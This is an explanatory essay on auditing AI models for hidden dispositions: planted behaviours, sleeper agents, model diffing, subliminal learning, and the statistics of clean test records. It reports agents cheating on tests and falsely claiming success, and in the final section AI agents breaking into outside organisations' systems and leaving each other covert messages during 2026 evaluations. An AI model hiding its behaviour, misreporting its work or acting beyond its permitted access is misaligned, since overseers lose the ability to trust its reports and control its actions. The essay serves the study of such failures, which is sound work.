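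A game with human teams is difficult to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator and planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could exchange messages with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

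| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Supplying the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives. In each, another AI model generates varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than it did without any extra tool. Petri's standard instructions focus on opportunities for sabotage, which may explain why its transcripts often misled the investigator.

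Some of the models in the study gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to work at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, and no tool for examining the models' internals helped. But when the models had to write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. When the investigator then tried this itself, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model can therefore reveal a trigger that the auditor would not have thought of, at least when the model was trained on many examples of that trigger.

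Examining the internals helped in other cases. On one version of the models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without either tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against admitting it.

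Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new audit method. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model. The method worked on all seven, but this result excludes models that rarely showed their behaviour even when someone tried to trigger it, which are the harder case for a real auditor.

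A disposition shared by many models can be easier to find, because several developers may search for it. If five developers each have an independent 40 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent. But some dispositions are harder to find than others. If half of them have a 70 per cent chance of detection in each audit and the rest have a 10 per cent chance, the average is still 40 per cent, but the chance that at least one of five audits succeeds falls to 70 per cent. It would be even lower if all five developers used the same tools and failed in the same cases.

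### Model diffing

Model diffing looks for internal features that differ between two models. It is especially useful for finding dormant dispositions because the auditor may not need to know the trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models that had been deliberately trained to have a narrow behaviour with the same models before that training. The differences in internal activity revealed what the training was about, even when the models were processing apparently unrelated text.

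In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that survived later safety training. Researchers have since used the models' internal activity to detect the behaviour, and model diffing to study how it works.

When two models have different designs, their internal activity does not line up, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. A crosscoder is a program that learns a common list of features for both. For each feature it has one vector that describes the feature's effect on model A and another for model B. If the lengths of these vectors are a and b, the ratio

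a/(a + b)

is close to 1 for a feature that matters only to A, close to 0 for one that matters only to B, and about 0.5 for one that matters equally to both. An auditor looks at the features near 0 or 1, because there are too many to read them all. A disposition that both models represent in the same way ends up near 0.5, among the features that the auditor ignores.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared pairs of models using a list of 131,072 features, with some reserved for each model. When they compared a Llama model with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. They also found a feature for Chinese Communist Party positions in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B when they compared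 it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

Both discoveries came from comparing a Chinese model with an American one. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not compare the Qwen and DeepSeek models with each other. If they had, the crosscoder would probably have placed the feature among the shared ones. Running this comparison would be a simple test of how easily model diffing misses a known feature that two developers' models share.

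The comparison may sometimes pick up a disposition that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still have the same concept but represent it differently. Two unrelated models could therefore share a bad disposition but represent it so differently that the crosscoder lists it as exclusive to each. The method is also fairly noisy. Most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only four of five training runs.

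Shared behaviour can also cancel out when researchers compare the probabilities that two models give to the next word. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses such a comparison to make a failure more frequent after fine-tuning has suppressed it. If the base model gives a word probability p and the fine-tuned model gives it probability q, the method calculates new probabilities in proportion to

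p × (p/q)^α,

where a larger α moves further from the fine-tuned model. Suppose that fine-tuning reduced the probability of a bad continuation from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With α = 1, its probability rises to about 9 per cent, which makes it much easier to observe. If fine-tuning left the probability at 1 per cent, p/q equals 1 and the method hardly changes it. The method can therefore amplify a failure that fine-tuning suppressed, but not one that both versions have equally often.

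### Choosing the comparison model

In practice, researchers should compare a model with one that lacks the suspected cause of the disposition, often an earlier version of the same model. Another company's newest model may be a poor choice.

| Suspected cause | Useful comparison | Comparison likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data or user feedback | The same model just before that training | Another model that had similar training |
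| Text that most developers use | A model trained without that text | An earlier version that had already learned from it |
| Another model's outputs | The same model before it learned from them | The model that produced them |

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is an example of the first row. The researchers studied models that behaved badly in many situations after training on narrow material such as insecure code or wrong advice. They subtracted the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's and ranked features by how much they had changed, which led them to a "toxic persona" feature. It ranked 58th even when they used only prompts from the training data and no questions designed to expose misbehaviour, so an auditor who read the top hundred features would have found it. The comparison works no matter how many other developers' models have the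 same feature, because it is made with the same model before the harmful training.

The rule is harder to follow when the suspected cause is text that nearly every developer uses. A developer would have to train a new model without that text. This is expensive for a large model, but a small one might be enough to test a specific suspicion. Outside auditors often have no earlier version to work with. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results with a reference model, but they point out that many frontier models have no natural one.

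Even with the right pair of models, an auditor who can see only their outputs will miss any difference that does not appear in the outputs collected. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of a base model with those of a version trained to assume that the user is female. Neither of the two methods it tested found this assumption; they found only that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and worse.

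### Subliminal learning

A model can acquire a disposition from another model's outputs even when those outputs look harmless. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seems unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then often names the owl. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model.

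Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting points. Their explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, the changes that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers also make it more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker transfer between different models to each model representing a trait partly in its own way.

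Later work has found transfer between different models, though usually much less. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured the increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
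|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The largest increase between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points, so transfer can be strong in particular cases even when the median is low. But some of the strongest results came from training the student for so long that its general language ability suffered, which a commercial developer would avoid.

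Sharing a starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The method requires compatible vocabularies and access to the teacher's probabilities. Developers can get these probabilities from their own models, and anyone can get them from a model with published weights.

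The strength of the transfer also depends on how a developer trains the student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. When training could change all of a student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. When training could change only a very small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it did so 87 per cent of the time. The transfer was therefore much stronger under a restriction that might seem a sensible precaution. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had concluded that the effect depends on LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this, and Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA.

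Within one company, a new model may start from the same weights as the model that writes its training data. The new model could then pick up a disposition from the other model even if the company removes every visible sign of it from the data. Because both models would then share the disposition, an auditor would need to compare the new model with a version of itself from before it was trained on that data.

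Transfer between companies is probably weaker, because most train their main models from different starting weights. But some companies start from another company's published model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. Behaviour visible in the training data can also pass between unrelated models. Szablewski and colleagues trained student models on answers from a teacher model with a different design, and those answers included examples of a planted quirk. They could select versions of the students that showed the quirk about as often as the teacher did.

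The experiments by Feng and Tang and their colleagues involve simple preferences, mostly for animals, that appear when someone asks about them. They do not test whether harmless-looking data can transmit a trigger together with the harmful behaviour attached to it. Subliminal learning is a plausible way for models to acquire the same dormant disposition, but these experiments are not evidence that this has happened.

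### The limits of planted behaviours

Researchers plant behaviours so that they know what an audit should find and can judge whether it succeeded. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in normal training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* calls the signals in its own models artificially strong, because normal training uses much more varied data and would leave weaker, more scattered traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

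Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that all versions showed it at similar rates. They then used activation oracles on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

| How the model learned the quirk | Average success in identifying it |
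|---|---|
| All direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk examples built into a normal stage of training | 10.8% |
| Answers from another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The last two rows are closer to how models from different developers could come to share a disposition, and their success rates are much lower. Even these rates come from audits that compared the model with a clean earlier version.

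Access to that clean version is the main reason to doubt that such results apply to shared dispositions. An experimenter who plants a behaviour in one model usually still has the original, which is otherwise almost identical to the altered model. Someone looking for a disposition that came from widely used training text may have no unaffected model for comparison. Suppose an audit succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a suitable comparison model and 10 per cent without one. If a suitable model exists in one case in five, the overall success rate is 16 per cent, but an experiment that always supplies the clean version would show a rate of 40 per cent.

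This objection applies mainly to model diffing. In AuditBench the investigator's best tools did not use a clean model, so they should not become less effective just because many models share a failure. The AuditBench results have a different weakness. Every model had a planted behaviour, and one right guess in ten counted as success. In a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and someone has to work out which guesses, if any, are true.

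Experiments can also understate what auditors can do. Sheshadri and colleagues stopped each investigation after Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had written 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words. They also trained the audited models not to admit the planted behaviour, whereas a model that acquired a disposition by accident might describe it when asked.

Researchers could use existing models to measure how much harder a behaviour is to find when both models being compared have it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in a Qwen model and a Llama model. An auditor could compare these two models without seeing either original, then repeat the comparison with a clean model in place of one of them. The difference in the auditor's success would measure the effect.

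## Judging what a clean test record shows

Customers and regulators often hear that several models passed several tests and nobody found a problem. What this shows depends on how many of the tests were independent, whether their inputs resemble real use, and whether anyone would have recognised a failure.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

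p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, since a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Ten thousand clean tests put the limit at 0.03 per cent, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but the record can't show that.

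The rule comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, as well as later advice to report an upper limit for complications that have not yet occurred. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that handles them all safely could still have a failure rate of 0.57 per cent. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test by chance.

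| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90.5% | 37% |

Passing 520 tests is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost none against 1 in 10,000.

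These figures assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template yields m prompts and the results within a template have correlation ρ, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get a rough effective number. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent.

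Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this calculation. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so nobody can work out the rate per answer, which is what matters to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result that came from repeated attempts at one task, which are not independent tests of many tasks. It also warns that a reported rate of 0 per cent, without the number of tests or a rounding rule, does not show that there were no failures. Four failures in 1,000 tests would round to 0 per cent.

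The test inputs must also resemble those in real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary ones, so this doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks. But a model that passes every test of one kind can still fail constantly on inputs of another, and the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate for kinds of input that the testers did not sample.

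To find out whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task with several steps, testers often start it from a prepared state at each step, because it so rarely completes the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They ask how many attempts at individual steps it could safely have in real use if its chance of completing the task must stay at or below 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the tests.

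A developer whose tests have found some failures can also estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next use reveals a new kind is 0.12 per cent. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper limit on that chance, which a developer can check after every test, stopping when it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit does not allow this, because someone who keeps checking it is more likely to stop when it is low by luck. Their method still needs someone or something to decide whether each output contains a failure. A blind spot counts as a success every time it appears, so neither this method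 nor the rule of three limits how likely it is to appear.

### What more models and more judges add

Suppose four developers' models each pass the same 10,000 tests. If a shared failure occurs on the same inputs in every model, the 40,000 clean results reveal no more about it than the first model's 10,000 did, and the upper limit on its rate is still 0.03 per cent. If each model had passed a different set of 10,000 tests, the limit would be 0.0075 per cent, because the testers would have tried four times as many inputs. For a failure unique to one model, only that model's 10,000 tests count in either case. However, testers who give each model different inputs can't compare the models' answers to the same question.

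Developers also use several models to judge one set of outputs. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is approximately

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of these, or 91 per cent. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99 per cent.

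Part of this result may come from the choice of questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. But the same calculation gave a similar number of effective judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a panel that checked labels on products for sale online. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more independent information than a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single judge in it, whereas in Kohli's study the best judge usually matched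 or beat the panel.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who have found many faults can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many remain. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many marked fish are in a second catch. If the first reviewer finds A faults, the second finds B, and they have C in common, the estimated total is

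A × B/C.

The reasoning is that if the second reviewer found half of the faults the first reviewer found, they probably found about half of all the faults. This fails when the same faults are hard for both to find. Suppose there are 100 faults, and neither reviewer can find 40 of them. Each reviewer finds 40 of the other 60, and by chance about 27 of these are the same. The estimated total is 40 × 40/27, or about 60. The reviewers have found 53 different faults, so they conclude that about 7 remain, when the true number is 47. The estimate leaves out the 40 faults that neither can find because those faults don't affect any of the three counts.

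More generally, let a and b be the chances that the two reviewers find a given fault, which vary from fault to fault. With a large number of faults N, the estimate will be close to

N × E[a]E[b]/(E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)).

This is the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's result, applied to finding faults instead of making them. Reviewers with similar blind spots have a positive covariance, which makes the estimate too low, so they should treat it as a minimum. The estimate is too high when the covariance is negative, as when one reviewer specialises in security and the other in wording.

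*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has data that can be used to test the formula. The material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors, for a true total of 150. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, reviewed it in fresh sessions. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 102 errors. The two models had found 85 between them, so the estimate implies that 17 were left, when there were actually 65.

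Two reviews by the same model give a worse estimate. Claude's other two runs found 37 and 29 errors, with 21 in common, so together they found 45. The estimated total is 51, about a third of the true number. If the two reviews had been independent, they would have shared only about 7 errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 35, compared with the 24 expected if their reviews had been independent.

Song measures the overlap between two reviews as the share of their combined findings that appear in both. The overlap was 52 to 62 per cent when the same model wrote both reviews and 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. A second model therefore adds some new findings, but a third may add few. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the number of errors found from 85 to 87. Some kinds of error are hard for all three models. Claude found 48 per cent of the factual errors but only 13 per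 cent of the errors where the material did not allow for its practical context. When GPT-5.4 could also see the original request, it found 58 per cent of the factual errors and 26 per cent of the context errors.

These numbers come from one author's preprint and depend on a program that matched findings to the planted errors. The program could credit a review that named the right line but misdescribed the error, and it may have missed some correct findings written in English because the answer key was in Korean. The comparison also does not separate the effect of a different reviewer from that of a better one, since a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

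False alarms are another problem with using capture-recapture on real work. In Song's study, about 70 per cent of the reviewers' findings did not match a planted error, although some may have been real defects. If two reviewers raise different false alarms, counting these as faults increases A and B but not C, so the estimate rises. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before it is counted. A low estimate from unconfirmed findings is not even a reliable minimum.

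### Planting faults to test the testers

Fault seeding measures directly how much testers miss. Someone adds known faults to a program without telling the testers, then counts how many they find. Gerald Weinberg proposed this in 1970 as a way to train and motivate programmers. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, where the system sometimes showed operators artificial aircraft, which kept them alert for rare intruders. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used planted faults to estimate how many real ones were left. If testers find a fraction q of the planted faults and F real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is F/q.

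This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 real faults were invisible to the team, and it found two-thirds of the other 60, which made 40 found in all. If someone plants 30 faults that are all of a kind the team can see, the team finds 20 of them, so q is two-thirds and the estimate is 60, the same wrong answer that capture-recapture gave. If 12 of the 30 planted faults are like the invisible ones, the team finds only 12 of the 30, so q is 0.4 and the estimate is 100, which is correct. But to get this mixture right, someone has to know that the team can't see 40 per cent of the real faults.

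Seeding can reveal a blind spot that capture-recapture would miss. If someone plants several kinds of fault and the testers find none of one kind, that is a clear warning, even if nobody knows how common such faults are. It helps if the planted faults come from someone other than the testers, because a model is unlikely to plant an error that it believes to be correct. According to Song's run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors that it later reviewed. Copies of faults that people have found in real use avoid this problem, but they represent only the kinds that someone eventually noticed.

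Seeding also improves the rule of three. If a check catches only a fraction q of failures, n clean tests limit the rate of catchable failures to 3/n and the rate of all failures to 3/(nq). The table shows the limit on the rate of all failures after 10,000 clean tests, depending on how many of 50 planted failures the check caught.

| Planted failures caught | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
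| 50 of 50 | 0.03% |
| 25 of 50 | 0.06% |
| 1 of 50 | 1.5% |
| 0 of 50 | None |

These limits treat the observed fraction as exact, but by the rule of three, a check that caught all 50 planted failures could still be missing up to 6 per cent of such failures. More seriously, a check may catch every planted failure of one kind and none of another, so the first row applies only to failures like the planted ones.

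### Safety techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers may also say that a model is safe because they used several safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai, gives an example of how much this could help. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincided. Even if a condition that defeats all ten arises only one time in 100, the chance of total failure is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures.

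Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven techniques had a real chance of failing under each of seven conditions. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, one using feedback from people, one from other AI systems, and one from a weaker supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then train a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals.

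| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | 4 | 0 |
| Training on narrow bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
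| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

Only Scientist AI is unaffected by the first condition, because it does not rely on training a goal-directed system to behave well. By these judgements, adding AI feedback to human feedback gives a developer no extra protection under any of the conditions, because AI feedback fails wherever human feedback does and is also open to collusion. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both fail.

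Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as prone to neither. Several of the counts change by one depending on which is right. The counts also depend on which techniques are on the list, and three of the seven are closely related methods that train models on feedback. Two techniques that may each fail under a condition will not necessarily fail in the same case. The table is therefore more useful for choosing techniques that might complement each other than for calculating the chance that they all fail.

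### Adding up correlated evidence

The same difficulty arises when someone combines many studies into one judgement about a model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

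Their first concern is undetected systematic errors in individual studies. Much of this research requires judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether a model's behaviour in an artificial experiment predicts its behaviour in real use. Training rewards agents for research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. In many sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Here, a developer might rely on a wrong assessment and release a dangerous model before anyone corrects the error.

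Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that agents make errors in complex work. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People caught these errors, so the figures don't show how many others go undetected. The paper proposes an experiment that would help estimate this. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The results of this method, called fault seeding, would depend on whether the hidden errors resemble those that agents make by accident.

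The second concern is that correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they may all be misleading.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that the model is scheming, a paper about a scheming model misses the scheming 30 per cent of the time, and a paper about a safe model never reports any. The second row below assumes a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper misses the scheming. If the theory is right, each paper independently misses it 12.5 per cent of the time, so the overall chance that any one paper misses it is still 30 per cent.

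| How the papers are related | Chance of scheming after one clean paper | After ten clean papers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.2% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| All rely on one theory | 3.2% | 2.2% |

When the ten papers share a theory, the last nine hardly change the estimated risk. Someone who treated the ten as independent would underestimate that risk by a factor of more than 30,000.

Correlations can arise because agents share weights, training data and a training process, because human reviewers share biases, and because different studies use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated. The formula for the effective number of judges would not capture this, because it uses only the correlations between pairs. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on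 whoever selected them.

The paper is an argument and does not measure how often assessments go wrong. Human researchers also share assumptions, and whether AI agents are worse in this respect is an empirical question. Song found that two reviews by one model overlap more than reviews by different models, which gives some support to the concern about many copies of the same agent.

### Which clean results still count

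Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, argues convincingly that a clean record still has value. A model that fails on 0.5 per cent of prompts is about 14 times as likely to pass 520 independent tests as one that fails on 1 per cent. That is substantial evidence, and for a common failure it may be all a buyer needs. But the same clean record hardly helps to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000, because the safer model is only about 1.3 times as likely to produce it.

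Clean results are among the most useful when testers check answers against an independent standard. If testers check court records for every case that a model cites and find none invented, the rule of three applies almost in full to the rate of invented cases, as long as the test questions resemble those that lawyers ask. The rule gives no limit on how often the model misreads real cases.

Where no such standard exists, a method with different assumptions adds more evidence than another test of the same kind. In the example of the ten papers, the chance of scheming was still 2.2 per cent at the end. Suppose an eleventh study misses a scheming model 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the papers' theory is right. If it also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent. Ten more papers based on the same theory would instead leave it at 2.2 per cent. A test of behaviour and an examination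 of the model's internals could complement each other in this way, provided the examination doesn't use the behavioural test to decide what counts as safe.

Testers can also show that their method finds the kind of failure they suspect. Kaur recommends first trying it on a reference model known to have the problem, much as auditors test their tools on models with planted behaviours. Suppose a search finds dangerous behaviour in 90 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then nine times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the search. If dangerous models failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts from a fixed set and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence.

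How often the search raises false alarms matters as much as how often it catches unacceptable models. If it also raised the alarm on 85 per cent of acceptable models, a clean result would be only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one. A whole search counts as only one trial, even if it involves a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. And a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

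A smaller clean record can therefore be better evidence than a larger one. Suppose one record has 40,000 clean results from four models on the same 10,000 inputs, all assessed by a single AI judge that nobody has tested on planted failures. The other has 2,000 clean results from one model on inputs drawn from real use, assessed by a check that caught 45 of 50 planted failures of the suspected kind. The smaller record puts the rate of such failures in that model below about 0.17 per cent. The larger one sets no limit until someone finds out whether the judge can recognise such failures.

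## Checking other developers' models after one failure is found

Before anyone has seen a dormant disposition, testers have to guess both what triggers it and what the bad behaviour looks like. After the first discovery, they know both. If the trigger comes up by chance in one test run in 10,000, and a model then misbehaves 30 per cent of the time, testers need about 100,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. With the trigger in every run, they need nine. Other developers can run the same short test on their own models, so the first discovery is more useful when many models share the failure.

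Something like this happened in 2026, after AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and most of the cases came to light only after OpenAI disclosed the first.

### From one intrusion to four developers

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network led staff to a cybersecurity test. A day later they found that OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the break-in.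 The agents were connected to the intrusion only when OpenAI's records were compared with Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI announced the result on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on a server meant for software packages, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test where agents were using the server the same way, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they shut down the compromised server, then restarted the tests two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that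 some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do its own search. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

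That search missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had not realised that those runs also had internet access. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) dates the announcement to 9 September.

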